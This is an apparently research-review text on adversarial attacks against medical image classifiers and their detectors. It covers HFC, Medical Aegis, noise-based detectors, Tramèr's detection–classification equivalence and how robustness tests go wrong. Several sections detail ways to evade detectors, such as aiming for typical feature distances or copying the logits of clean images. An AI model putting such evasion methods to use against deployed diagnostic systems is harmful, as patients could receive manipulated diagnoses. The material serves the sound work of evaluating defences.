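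This attack uses a fixed weighted sum, the design that Bryniarski and colleagues criticise, but the conflict between its terms is mild. The clouds describe clean images of the target class, so both terms initially move the features in the same direction, from "healthy" to "diseased". They conflict only after the image has passed the centre of the cloud.

An older way to hide an attack is to copy the features of a clean guide image. This is harder than necessary because the guide has its own background and lesions, and a tiny perturbation can't reproduce all of their effects in every layer. With HFC, the features only have to resemble those of the target class in general. Attacking a single detector's score, such as the density penalty, is easier still, but the features may remain abnormal in ways that detector doesn't measure.

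### Results at one grey level

Yao and colleagues tested HFC on ResNets, using 3,663 retinal photographs, 5,863 chest X-rays labelled "normal" or "pneumonia", and their brain CT scans. The table gives the detectors' AUCs against PGD with a budget of 1/256, first without HFC and then with it.

| Detector's AUC | Retina | Chest X-ray | Brain CT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 99.4% → 73.4% | 100% → 82.3% | 100% → 61.5% |
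| LID | 99.6% → 73.2% | 100% → 49.1% | 100% → 49.3% |
| Mahalanobis | 100% → 4.2% | 100% → 0.0% | 100% → 0.0% |
| Support vector machine | 99.8% → 23.1% | 100% → 5.8% | 100% → 75.5% |
| Neural network on features | 100% → 58.6% | 100% → 33.7% | not tested |
| Bayesian uncertainty | 61.9% → 35.9% | 49.2% → 26.2% | 100% → 43.7% |

The perturbations still changed the diagnosis for 99.5% of the retinal images, 90.9% of the X-rays and all of the brain scans. Results for the CW and momentum attacks were similar, although Mahalanobis distance still had an AUC of 33% against CW on retinal images.

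When Yao and colleagues set kernel density to reject 10% of clean retinal images, it caught only 13% of the attacks, little better than flagging images at random, despite an AUC of 73%. LID caught 36%, the neural network 8% and Mahalanobis distance none. On the X-rays, kernel density caught half of the PGD attacks but only 7% of the BIM attacks. The two methods differ only in PGD's random start, so the higher figure may not be reliable.

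HFC weakened the Mahalanobis distance detector most because the attack's penalty has almost the same formula as the detector's score. The attack therefore minimises that score directly, even though Yao and colleagues assume an attacker who doesn't know which detector is in use. The results for the other detectors are better evidence that HFC works against detectors it wasn't designed around.

Yao and colleagues used small test sets of about 218 retinal images, 322 X-rays and 74 brain scans. These were the images left after they set some aside to train the classifiers and detectors and discarded those the classifiers got wrong. They trained the detectors only on ordinary attacks. A defender who had seen HFC images could train on those too, but the results don't show how well that would work.

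The mixture model contributes less than the distance penalty. In a test on retinal images, the average AUC of the six detectors was 55% with one mixture component and 50% with 64. The size of the budget matters more. A larger budget makes a plain attack easier to detect, but it makes HFC harder to detect because HFC uses it to bring the features closer to normal.

Yao and colleagues also tested whether HFC's distance could detect non-adversarial anomalies. They pasted artificial lesions into clean images and measured the distance in the last layer. The AUC was 85% to 97% on retinal images and 94% to 99.7% on X-rays. The model of clean features therefore describes normal images reasonably well, as long as nobody is optimising against it.

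### Rivals, substitutes and photographs

Yao and colleagues compared HFC with four other detector-aware attacks, all built on BIM with the same budget. Two copied the features of a guide image, chosen either at random or for its similarity to the original. The other two added either the kernel density or the LID score to the loss. The table leaves out the random guide because its results on X-rays are identical to those for the closest guide on retinal images, which is probably a copying error.

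| X-rays, 1/256 | Closest guide | Aimed at density | Aimed at LID | HFC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 53.1% | 100% | 70.9% | 95.8% |
| Kernel density AUC | 80.1% | 58.2% | 84.0% | 70.8% |
| LID AUC | 71.3% | 71.7% | 77.1% | 53.6% |
| Mahalanobis AUC | 38.3% | 66.9% | 66.6% | 0.0% |
| Neural network AUC | 87.7% | 95.6% | 96.6% | 32.6% |

The attack aimed at the kernel density detector beat HFC against it, including by 52% to 74% on retinal images. HFC's results against that detector therefore aren't a worst case, and a defender relying on it would have to expect a stronger attack than HFC. But the same attack had little effect on the neural network detector, while HFC weakened every detector.

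The attack designed to evade LID is a weak comparison for HFC. It did worse than HFC against LID on both kinds of image, although an attack designed for one detector should do at least as well against that detector as a general attack. LID is hard to optimise because an image's nearest neighbours change as the attack alters the image, and a better version of the attack might narrow the gap.

In a harder test, Yao and colleagues trained a substitute network with the same architecture and training data as the original. They computed the attack on the substitute with a budget of 4/256, then tried the images on the original network and its detectors. Each cell shows the result for BIM without HFC, then with it.

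| Substitute model, 4/256 | Retina, ResNet-50 | Retina, VGG-16 | X-ray, ResNet-50 | X-ray, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 83.2% → 68.2% | 88.6% → 73.2% | 85.8% → 76.4% | 98.3% → 88.9% |
| Kernel density AUC | 98.7% → 78.0% | 72.3% → 50.9% | 92.6% → 89.4% | 46.4% → 34.6% |
| LID AUC | 99.5% → 68.0% | 81.5% → 64.6% | 79.5% → 71.5% | 81.3% → 49.4% |
| Mahalanobis AUC | 100% → 9.1% | 89.6% → 18.2% | 95.4% → 85.9% | 89.2% → 8.6% |
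| Neural network AUC | 100% → 43.8% | 95.2% → 16.7% | 99.5% → 79.5% | 98.5% → 69.5% |

HFC lowered the attack's success rate by 9 to 15 points here, but hardly lowered it on retinal images when the attacker had the model itself. It also did little to evade detection on the X-ray ResNet, where Mahalanobis distance and kernel density both kept AUCs above 85%. Features that look normal in the substitute model evidently don't always look normal in the target. An attacker without the target's architecture and training data would usually do worse.

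The last comparison was with everyday photographs. The second and third columns are again the fairest to compare, since they use twice the smallest budget that works reliably on each kind of image.

| Detector's AUC with HFC | CIFAR-10, 8/256 | CIFAR-10, 16/256 | X-ray, 1/256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 30.1% | 24.0% | 71.3% |
| LID | 58.7% | 54.1% | 48.6% |
| Mahalanobis | 82.7% | 76.4% | 0.0% |
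| Support vector machine | 87.9% | 85.8% | 16.7% |
| Neural network on features | 87.3% | 80.7% | 31.8% |

Yao and colleagues conclude that adapted attacks are easier to hide in medical images. The results for four of the five detectors fit this conclusion, though only narrowly for LID, while kernel density shows the opposite. The difference in image size could produce the same pattern, because the larger X-rays give the attacker far more freedom to adjust the features of many layers at once.

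Yao and colleagues note that HFC doesn't combine directly with Auto-PGD, which sets its step size based on the loss. Adding the HFC penalty disrupts that rule, probably because the total loss can improve while the diagnosis stays the same. The problem looks practical rather than fundamental, since *GraphRectify* (2026) tests its detectors with a modified Auto-PGD that includes a detector term and reduces the step size on a schedule.

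### What an AUC near 0% means

In the results above, Yao and colleagues treat a lower AUC as better for the attacker, even down to zero. An AUC of 4.2% means that in about 96 of 100 pairs of one clean and one attacked image, the detector scores the clean image as more suspicious. They note that HFC pushes Mahalanobis scores below those of clean images, but don't consider how a defender might use this. The argument that follows is an inference from their equations and scores, not a result they report.

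HFC draws features towards the centre of a cloud, where real images are rare. In the two-feature example, the squared distance from the centre, measured in standard deviations, averages 2 for clean images but is only 0.06 for the attacked image. If the cloud is Gaussian, just 3% of clean images lie that close. With a thousand independent features, nearly every clean image would have a squared distance between 850 and 1,150, so an image with a squared distance of 100 would stand out.

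A detector could therefore flag unusually low scores as well as unusually high ones. On the X-rays and brain scans, where the AUC against PGD was 0.0%, nearly every attacked image must have scored below nearly every clean one. A second threshold at the low end would have caught almost all of the attacks while rejecting only a few clean images. The gain on retinal images is harder to predict, since an AUC of 4.2% allows some overlap between attacked and clean scores. If the attacked images were spread evenly among the lowest 8.4% of clean scores, for instance, rejecting the lowest 5% of clean images would catch about 60% of the attacks.

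On this reading, the best-hidden attacks are often those with an AUC near 50%, such as HFC's against the LID detector on X-rays. But an AUC of 50% doesn't guarantee that an attack is hidden, because half of the attacked images could score too low and the other half too high. Checking for this requires the full distribution of scores.

The same weakness affects other detector-aware attacks. Three of the four detectors that Bryniarski and colleagues broke had AUCs clearly below 50%. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) attacked four common detectors on CIFAR-10 through the detectors' own scores, lowering their AUCs to between 0.5% and 3%. With a second threshold, all four would probably have caught many of those images.

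An attacker who expected the second threshold could easily respond by aiming for a typical score instead of the lowest possible one. Carlini and Wagner's density penalty already stops at the median. The attack Vashagh and Razavi-Far use to train their own detector goes further, with a penalty that grows when an image is further from the clean pattern than usual or closer to it. HFC would only need to penalise the distance's difference from the clean average instead of the distance itself.

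In the two-feature example, the attacker could aim for (2.0, 2.3), which is one standard deviation from the centre in each feature and so has exactly the average squared distance of 2. The probability of disease there is 76%, compared with the 67% that HFC reached near the centre, so the attacker could look like an ordinary patient without losing any confidence in the diagnosis. A real network has dozens of layers, and the attacker would have to reach a typical distance in all of them while changing each pixel by at most one grey level. That requirement is still looser than hitting the centre of every cloud, and HFC came close enough to the centres that Mahalanobis distance missed every X-ray attack.

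## Have newer detectors held up?

A few newer detectors have kept fairly high AUCs against detector-aware attacks, but their own designers wrote those attacks, some of which appear weak based on the published numbers. The strongest claim for medical images comes from Medical Aegis, a 2021 system with reported AUCs of 98.7% to 100% against an attacker who knows everything about it. A simpler medical detector from October 2026 adds random noise to the image. Its designers don't report testing it against a detector-aware attack, and similar detectors for everyday photographs failed completely once someone attacked them properly.

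### Medical Aegis

In *Medical Aegis*, Yao, He and Zhou (2021) wanted to stop attacks like the hierarchical feature constraint (HFC), which keeps an attacked image's features close to those of clean images. When they repeated their stress test on a retinal ResNet-50 with a budget of 4/256, BIM could raise the average activation of the penultimate layer by 481%, but that of the first layer by only 7%. Early layers are therefore a better place to look for traces that the attacker can't remove.

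The system's Shield component is a set of small neural networks, one for each diagnosis. Each network takes features from four depths of the classifier and scores how closely they resemble those of a clean image with that network's diagnosis. During training, PGD perturbs images of the other class to raise this score as much as possible, and the network learns to score them low. At test time, the classifier makes a diagnosis, and the Shield network for that diagnosis accepts or rejects the image.

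The other part, Cushion, compresses the image as a JPEG before it reaches the classifier. This discards some of the fine detail that attacks exploit. In the stress test, fairly strong compression cut the 481% rise to 54%. The milder setting in the final system lowered a retinal VGG-16's accuracy by only 0.1 points.

The white-box attack on this system adds Shield's score to the CW loss and takes 100 steps with a budget of 16/256. JPEG compression involves rounding, which has no useful gradient. The attack therefore compresses the image normally when it computes the loss, but computes the gradient as if compression had changed nothing. As printed, the equation appears to make the images easier to detect. In practice the attack evidently made them harder to detect, because it cut the AUC of a version of Shield that used only the deepest of the four layers to 42%.

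| Detector's AUC | Retina, ResNet-50 | Retina, VGG-16 | X-ray, ResNet-50 | X-ray, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shield, HFC attack | 97.7% | 98.5% | 96.8% | 99.0% |
| Shield, white-box | 90.6% | 92.0% | 90.2% | 91.0% |
| Shield, white-box with shrinking steps | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.7% | 91.8% |
| Full system, HFC attack | 99.9% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Full system, white-box | 99.1% | 100% | 100% | 99.7% |
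| Full system, white-box with shrinking steps | 98.7% | 100% | 100% | 99.7% |

Most of the detector's performance came from the early layers. A version that used only the shallowest of the four VGG-16 layers still reached 99.9% against the white-box attack.

The attack may have been weaker than it could have been. Yao and colleagues shrank the steps after the 50th iteration to strengthen it, but Shield then did better on every network. Read literally, their rule divides the step size by ten at every later iteration, so the attack would practically stop halfway. If the last 50 steps were still making progress at full size, 100 steps may not have been enough. A single FGSM step that ignored the detector also lowered Shield's AUC on the X-ray ResNet to 89.5%, slightly below its AUC against the 100-step attack with full knowledge of the detector. The published scores don't show how many of those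 FGSM images fooled the classifier, so some may have been harmless.

The full system showed a similar oddity on retinal images. Its AUC fell to between 92% and 94% against the original CW attack, which minimises total distortion without taking the detector into account. Shield alone had scored about 97%, so adding compression made detection worse. Yao and colleagues suspect that Shield overfits to detector-aware attacks. Compression may also have erased the attack's very small perturbations, leaving nothing harmful to detect.

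Shield closely resembles an earlier defence for CIFAR-10 by Yin and colleagues (2020), who also trained one detector per class on adversarial examples. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) cut that defence's robust accuracy from 30% to 11%, with the detector set to reject 5% of clean images. They had at first expected the defence to resist their attacks. Their attack was stronger than the designers' own, which raised the scores of all the wrong classes' detectors when only the detector for the predicted class matters.

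That mistake can't have affected Medical Aegis, because its tasks have only one wrong class. However, the improved attack also pushed the image into the target class before raising the detector's score, while the attack on Medical Aegis optimized a fixed sum of the two objectives. The gradient shortcut for JPEG is another possible weakness. Compression raised the AUC by about 6 to 10 points, and part of that gain may come from the attacker's poor gradient.

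### Testing a diagnosis with noise

The October 2026 detector, described in *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, 2026), needs no training. It adds Gaussian noise to an image, runs the classifier again, and measures how far the predicted probability moves. It repeats this eight times, takes the median, and flags the image if this median is more than twice the standard deviation of the changes in clean images. The idea is that weak noise disrupts a carefully tuned perturbation but leaves a real sign of disease intact.

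Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska tested three architectures (ResNet50V2, InceptionV3 and a vision transformer) on pneumonia in X-rays, disease in retinal photographs and tumours in brain MRI. The attacks were FGSM, BIM, PGD and DeepFool, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the class. On average the detector caught 94.8% of attacks and wrongly flagged 3.0% of clean images. Its lowest detection rate was 81.7%, for FGSM attacks on the ResNet50V2 model for retinal photographs. These figures may be slightly optimistic, because they apparently chose the noise strength for each model on the same test images.

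They also discarded attacks that failed to change the diagnosis, including 29% of the FGSM images. In one X-ray test they kept the failed attacks, and detection was 86.1% over all 624 images. That figure understates the detector's performance because it includes images the network had misread before the attack. Over the 557 images it had read correctly, detection was 93.8%, compared with about 99% in the main test. Many of the extra misses were probably failed attacks, which do no harm.

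More seriously, each attack stopped as soon as the class changed. This leaves the image just across the decision boundary, where noise can easily push it back. An invented two-class example shows the effect. The lead is the logit of the class predicted before noise is added minus the logit of the other class, and a negative lead means the noise has changed the diagnosis.

| Image | Lead before noise | Lead after noise | Change in lead | Change in probability |
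|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 6 | 5.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 points |
| Attack stopped at the flip | 0.5 | −4 | 4.5 | 60 points |
| Attack that kept going | 15 | 7 | 8 | 0.1 points |
| Attack that imitates a clean image | 6 | 5.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 points |

The detector relies on the predicted probability, which hardly changes when the predicted class has a large lead over the others. An ordinary attack might therefore escape detection simply by taking more steps. Detection based on Bayesian uncertainty had failed in a similar way against the basic iterative method (BIM) when the attack was run well past the decision boundary.

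Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska describe their method as state of the art partly because of "the inability to craft an adaptive attack", arguing that a perturbation can hardly survive noise. They do not report trying to craft such an attack.

### How earlier noise tests failed

Researchers had already defeated very similar detectors for everyday photographs. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, compared logits instead of probabilities, so their test would also catch the third image in the table. For a predicted class y and each rival class i, it computes

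Δᵢ = average over noise δ of [zᵢ(x + δ) − z_y(x + δ)] − [zᵢ(x) − z_y(x)],

which is how much of its lead over class i the predicted class loses when noise is added. After rescaling these values for each pair of classes, the detector flags the image if any of them is too high. As *Are Odds Really Odd?* (2019) explains, the class that gains from the noise is also the detector's guess at the true diagnosis.

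On CIFAR-10, the test caught 99.1% of PGD images at a budget of 8/255 and flagged only 0.2% of clean ones. Roth and colleagues also found that noise raised the probability of the true class but usually didn't make it the top prediction. Their PGD attack ran for a fixed 20 steps, whereas the attacks in the medical experiment stopped as soon as the predicted diagnosis changed. Noise almost always restored the original diagnosis in the medical experiment, which suggests that the stopping rule made detection easier.

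Roth and colleagues did try a detector-aware attack. It used a standard method for random defences, which averages the gradient over many draws of the noise:

g = (1/n) Σ ∇ₓL(x + δₖ, y).

A step along this average favours perturbations that still work after the noise. With 100 draws per step, the attack lowered the detection rate from 99.1% to 71.4%, at a false alarm rate of 4.5%.

Averaging alone wasn't enough, and Tramèr and colleagues worked out why. The detector responds to the gap between the lead before noise and the lead after it. Averaging makes the lead after noise larger, but PGD also keeps increasing the lead before noise, so the gap can stay abnormal. They therefore changed the aim of the attack. They picked a clean image x_t from another class and made the attacked image copy its logits by minimising

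‖z(x′) − z(x_t)‖².

This produces the last image in the table, which the classifier labels with no more confidence than a clean one. The attack fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught only 17% of the images, or 10% in a version that combined ten kinds of noise. Averaging the new loss over the noise reduced detection to 0%. *Are Odds Really Odd?* independently presented a very similar attack.

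A defence by Hu and colleagues (2019) rejected an image if noise changed the prediction too much, or if an attack needed too many steps to change it. The second test was meant to catch images on which the classifier was overconfident. To pass both tests, an image has to be far enough from the classifier's decision boundary to survive noise but close enough for an attack to cross it quickly. Tramèr and colleagues made an adversarial example that the classifier misclassified with high confidence, then searched along the line between it and the original image for an image that passed both tests. On CIFAR-10, this attack cut the classifier's accuracy to 0% without the detector flagging anything.

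These experiments did not include the medical detector or medical images, so they don't prove that the detector would fail. But both attacks rely on general properties of noise tests, and the medical version lacks the confidence checks that the older ones had. A noise test might be more useful on an adversarially trained classifier, where Tramèr and colleagues note that it is hard to make one image's logits match another's.

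### Two recent detectors for everyday images

Two detectors from October 2026 did face detector-aware attacks. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) uses a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. It compares each image with 70 general prompts on topics such as animals, vehicles and food, and summarises the pattern of scores in 43 numbers. The summary includes whether related prompts get similar scores, how far the pattern is from that of clean images, and how much it changes when the image is slightly shifted or blurred. A small neural network then uses the summary to decide whether the image is adversarial.

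The table compares ordinary attacks with detector-aware ones, using similar versions of the same image encoder. The Flow attack bends the image slightly instead of changing the brightness of its pixels.

| Detector's AUC | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, detector-aware | STL-10, ordinary | STL-10, detector-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 98.9% | 82.4% | 98.0% | 86.0% |
| CW | 99.6% | 78.6% | 98.2% | 81.4% |
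| Flow | 99.9% | 76.9% | 99.5% | 84.1% |

The AUC fell by 12 to 23 points, though the exact drops are uncertain because the two sets of tests followed different protocols. The worst-case AUC may be much lower. Under the same detector-aware attacks, four older detectors, including Mahalanobis distance and LID, kept average AUCs of 66% to 69% on CIFAR-10. In *Learning to Verify*, the same two researchers had driven four common detectors close to zero. The models and detectors may have differed, but a gap that large suggests the attack here was weaker. This is hard to check because Vashagh and Razavi-Far don't give the loss they used.

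*GraphRectify*, by the same researchers, addresses the problem that a detector based on a classifier's features stops working when someone replaces the classifier. Their detector summarises the features from four stages of the network and analyses how the summaries relate to each other. When the classifier changes, the detector keeps what it learned about these relations, and only a small set of new layers has to be trained to translate the new network's features.

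Every final test of GraphRectify used a detector-aware attack with a budget of 8/255, so there are no results against an ordinary attack for comparison. GraphRectify's AUC averaged 87.7% over three image sets, three changes of classifier and different amounts of training data, compared with 84.0% for a detector trained from scratch on the new classifier. The attacks reduced the classifier's accuracy to 9%.

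The attacks were less successful at fooling the detector, and the longer ones did worse. The AUC was 83.6% against one FGSM step, 87.4% against 20 steps of PGD and 91.2% against a 100-step attack modelled on Auto-PGD. A longer attack should evade the detector at least as well as a single step. The likely cause is the loss, which gives equal, fixed weights to fooling the classifier and evading the detector. The extra steps can keep making the classifier more wrong at the expense of evading the detector, which Bryniarski and colleagues called "perturbation waste". Their attack, which pursues one aim at a time, would be a better test, and the 87.7% probably overestimates the detector's worst-case performance.

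### Why detection may be no easier than diagnosis

All of these detectors are built on the assumption that spotting an attacked image is easier than diagnosing it correctly. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proved that the two problems are equivalent, apart from a factor of two in the perturbation budget and a possibly enormous amount of computation.

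Call a detector robust on an image x at budget ε if it accepts x with the correct diagnosis and, for every altered version within ε, either rejects it or still gives the correct diagnosis. Tramèr shows how to turn this detector into a classifier that never rejects anything and is robust on the same image at ε/2. For a possibly altered image x̂, the classifier works as follows:

- If the detector accepts x̂, give the detector's diagnosis.
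- If it rejects x̂, search all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and give that image's diagnosis.
- If there is no such image, guess.

Suppose the detector is robust at two grey levels and the attacker has changed each pixel by at most one. The original image x is then within one level of the attacked image x̂, so the search has at least one acceptable image to find. It may find a different image x′ instead, but x′ is also within one level of x̂, so it is within two levels of x. The detector is robust at that distance, so any image it accepts there has the correct diagnosis.

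Conversely, a classifier that is robust at ε/2 becomes a detector that is robust at ε if it rejects every image that has a differently classified neighbour within ε/2. The same idea appears in error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

The search is what makes the classifier impractical, because there are far too many possible images to check. Tramèr therefore uses the theorem as a plausibility check. A detector's published error rates give a rough lower limit on the robust accuracy it claims:

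robust accuracy ≥ 1 − (false alarm rate + missed attack rate + classifier's error rate).

If that number is far above what the best robust classifiers achieve at half the budget, either the detector has led to a breakthrough in classification or the claim is wrong. The claims for 12 of 14 published detectors implied such a breakthrough, but none of their papers mentioned one. The claim for the Mahalanobis detector, for example, implied at least 81% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 10/255, when the best robust classifier had 59%.

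Passing the check is weak evidence that a detector works. The noise test by Roth and colleagues was one of the two that passed, because their own detector-aware attack had already lowered the figure they claimed for it to 66%, below the best classifier's 79%. Even so, Tramèr and colleagues had cut its detection rate to zero.

Medical Aegis isn't among the 14, but the same reasoning applies. An AUC of 100% means that some threshold separates every clean image from every attacked one. If the retinal VGG-16 result held against every possible attack at 16/256, it would imply a classifier with more than 99% accuracy at 8/256. The adversarially trained networks that Mouton and colleagues tested kept 57% to 74% accuracy at about half that budget. Their images were much smaller and their tasks different, and telling a healthy retina from a diseased one may be easier. Even so, a classifier that robust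 would be a more important result than the detector.

This argument is weakest on computation. An impractical classifier could in principle be far more robust than any practical one, which would make a good detector less surprising. Tramèr answers that nobody knows how to turn extra computation at test time into robustness, and that the evidence suggests the limit is a shortage of training data instead. This is a reason to doubt the detectors, but he doesn't claim it proves they fail. Defences with mathematical guarantees fit the predicted factor of two. On CIFAR-10, one such classifier guaranteed 39% accuracy against perturbations of up to 4/255, and a later detector guaranteed 37% at 8/255.

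Tramèr thinks this method is unlikely to yield an efficient version of the conversion, but the question remains open. He also leaves open whether a similar theorem could show that randomness at test time, which the noise detectors depend on, doesn't make robustness easier to achieve. The proof doesn't cover adversarial patches like those Finlayson and colleagues used. It relies on a measure of distance in which the size of two combined changes is at most the sum of their separate sizes. The usual measure of a patch, the size of the single block of pixels it covers, doesn't have that property.

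## How are these attacks used to test defences, and what survives them?

Researchers test a defence by attacking the model it protects and measuring how much accuracy remains. Among the defences tried on medical images, adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images, has the best record, but it usually lowers accuracy on clean images. Researchers have tested many other medical defences only against weak attacks, so the published scores are weak evidence of how much protection these defences give.

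### What a weak attack hides

Measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy, because a better attack might make the classifier misclassify more images. The overestimate varies between defences, so a weak attack can rank them incorrectly.

The benchmark in *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* compares six ResNet-18 networks that sort retinal photographs into four grades of diabetic retinopathy. One network had no defence, and the other five used different versions of adversarial training. The photographs came from Messidor, a public set of 1,200, with 960 used for training and 240 for testing. The attacks could change each pixel value by at most eight grey levels.

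| Accuracy | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 50.0% | 20.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Standard adversarial training | 46.7% | 35.8% | 30.0% | 29.2% | 28.3% |
| TRADES | 44.6% | 19.2% | 15.4% | 16.3% | 12.5% |
| MART | 42.5% | 39.2% | 37.1% | 40.4% | 36.7% |
| MPAdvT | 47.3% | 37.7% | 34.3% | 30.7% | 29.8% |
| HAT | 46.7% | 13.3% | 11.3% | 6.3% | 1.7% |

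Someone who tested only with FGSM would conclude that the undefended network was more robust than TRADES and HAT. Testing with 20-step PGD corrects that mistake, but HAT still classifies 27 of the 240 images correctly, and AutoAttack reduces that to four. For standard adversarial training, switching from PGD to AutoAttack lowers the number of correctly classified images by only four. PGD was therefore a fair test of standard adversarial training but a poor test of HAT.

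### A sound test, stage by stage

Clean accuracy needs to be checked first, because an attacker can't change the output of a network that gives every image the same answer. On a two-class version of the retinal task, MART looked the most robust of the six, with 49.2% accuracy under AutoAttack at eight grey levels. But its accuracy on clean images was only 55.0%, and always choosing the more common class would score at least 50%.

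The next step is to plot the network's accuracy against the attack budget, from zero to a budget large enough to destroy that accuracy. At half the brightness range, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no network can do better than giving the same answer every time. Testing at a single budget can also miss a collapse just above it. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026), a small network was trained to classify pictures of clothing while under attack with a budget of 0.1, a tenth of the brightness range. It kept 73.0% accuracy at that budget but 8.4% at 0.2.

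The tester then increases the number of steps until the loss stops rising and further steps don't change the classification of any more images. Durgule's attacks used steps of a quarter of the budget, and the loss levelled off within 20 steps. Another network or step size may require many more steps.

Restarts from several random points come after that, and an image counts as robust only if it survives every run.

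AutoAttack is the fifth stage, and its running time is rarely a good reason to skip it. In the benchmark, it took about 12 minutes on one graphics processor for the retinal images, compared with 23 seconds for PGD. The standard version doesn't work with fewer than four classes, but the benchmark includes AutoAttack results for two-class and three-class tasks, with no explanation of how they were obtained.

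AutoAttack's settings are fixed and don't account for a detector or a step that cleans the image first, so the last stage is an attack built for the particular defence. If the defence includes a detector, the attack's loss includes the detector's score. An adversarially trained classifier has no extra parts, so an ordinary white-box attack already targets the whole defence. The final robust accuracy counts only the images on which every attack failed.

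### Signs of gradient masking

A defence with gradient masking makes the gradients useless to the attacker without removing the model's errors. Some results give it away, because they shouldn't happen if the gradient attack is working:

- One FGSM step does more damage than many PGD steps.
- A transfer attack or an attack without gradients beats a white-box attack.
- Accuracy stays level or rises as the budget grows.
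- Accuracy remains high at budgets that would erase the image.

Gradient masking can occur without any defence. On a two-class skin task in the survey's benchmark, PGD left an undefended ResNet-18 with 12.5% accuracy at four grey levels and 12.8% at eight. At eight levels, Square Attack, which uses no gradients, cut accuracy to 2.9%, and CW cut it to 2.1%. PGD probably did worse because its cross-entropy gradient had rounded to zero, although differences in the attacks' settings could also have contributed.

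A badly configured attack can produce the same symptoms. On the two-class retinal task, with a perturbation budget of one grey level, the undefended network kept 21.3% accuracy under PGD but only 13.3% under Square Attack. The benchmark's PGD took steps as large as the whole budget, which may have made it oscillate. A tester who sees these symptoms knows that the gradient attack is failing but still has to find out why.

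Depending on the cause, the attacker can ignore the rounding in JPEG compression when calculating the gradient, average the gradient over random noise, or replace cross-entropy with a loss on the gap between logits.

The usual reference for gradient masking is *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018). According to *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), that paper broke eight defences at once, and Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen in 2020. The later result is more worrying for anyone reading a defence paper, because the designers of those thirteen defences had already tried to adapt their attacks to them. Readers therefore need to know whether a paper's adapted attack was a good one, as well as whether it included one.

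In August 2026, Durgule looked for signs in the path of an attack that would reveal a weak test of a defence. The experiment recorded every step of PGD on 3,000 correctly classified images for each of three networks, one trained normally and two trained on attacks with budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. It measured how the loss rose, how similar the directions of successive gradients were, and the step at which each image was first misclassified.

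| | Normal training | Trained at 0.1 | Trained at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 91.6% | 86.0% | 84.4% |
| Robust accuracy at 0.1 | 0.0% | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Robust accuracy at 0.2 | 0.0% | 8.4% | 68.2% |

The two adversarially trained networks had similar loss curves, with final values about 12.5% apart, but their robust accuracy at 0.2 differed by 60 points. Durgule concludes that the loss curve doesn't measure robustness, while the step at which images fail clearly distinguishes the two networks.

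That comparison isn't fair, because the published curves come from attacks with a budget of 0.1. At that budget the two networks were almost equally robust, so one would expect similar loss curves. Curves at 0.2 might have looked quite different.

At the first step, successive gradients had an average cosine similarity (1 means the same direction) of 0.76 in the network trained at 0.1 and 0.20 in the one trained at 0.2, which was more robust. Gradients that keep changing direction therefore don't prove that a defence is masking them, and a network with smooth gradients isn't necessarily robust. The experiment used one small network on 28 × 28 images, so these numbers may not carry over to medical classifiers.

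### How medical papers test their defences

The survey lists about 70 papers on defences for medical images, published between 2018 and 2024, with the attacks each one used. Five of the papers used AutoAttack, and seven used only FGSM. The list names the attacks but doesn't show how many steps they took or whether anyone adapted them to the defence.

In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Diagnostic Models by Adversarial Attack*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) defended three networks, for melanoma, diabetic retinopathy and 14 chest diseases, with two new versions of adversarial training. MPAdvT varies the budget and the number of steps during training. MAAdvT puts extra weight on images for which the network gives the true class a low probability. The final test used PGD with only four steps and a budget of four grey levels, which leaves open whether the defences would withstand longer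 attacks.

| Accuracy under 4-step PGD | Melanoma | Retina | Chest X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.0% | 0.0% | 45.0% |
| Standard adversarial training | 80.2% | 25.0% | 81.6% |
| MPAdvT | 82.4% | 31.1% | 83.9% |
| MAAdvT | 82.8% | 34.0% | not tested |

Four attack steps may be too few to test a defence. With the same settings, an undefended ResNet-50 kept 36% accuracy on the skin images and an undefended VGG19 kept 53%. Ma and colleagues had reduced a ResNet-50 on skin images to 0.4% accuracy with 20 steps and a quarter of the perturbation budget. Either the four-step attack was weak, or Xu and colleagues reused perturbations from another network for this comparison.

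A bigger problem with the melanoma scores is that they may come from a network that hardly uses the image. The published accuracies of five other skin networks are consistent with a test set of 379 images, the size of the test set in a 2016 skin-lesion contest. The contest set contains 304 benign lesions, so a network that labelled every image benign would score 80.2%, exactly the result for standard adversarial training.

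Another of Xu and colleagues' measurements supports the same interpretation. They counted how often each network changed its answer as they gradually blurred, tilted or otherwise distorted the images. MPAdvT reduced this rate from 9.5% to 0.0% on skin images and from 12.4% to 0.0% on retinal ones. They present this as robustness, but a network that gave every image the same answer would also score 0.0%. This is an inference from their figures. The defended networks' accuracy on clean images would help to settle it, but they don't report it.

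The survey's benchmark later tested MPAdvT more fully. On the four-grade retinal task in the first table, MPAdvT beat standard adversarial training by 4.3 points under PGD but by only 1.5 points under AutoAttack. With 240 test images, a 1.5-point difference is about four images.

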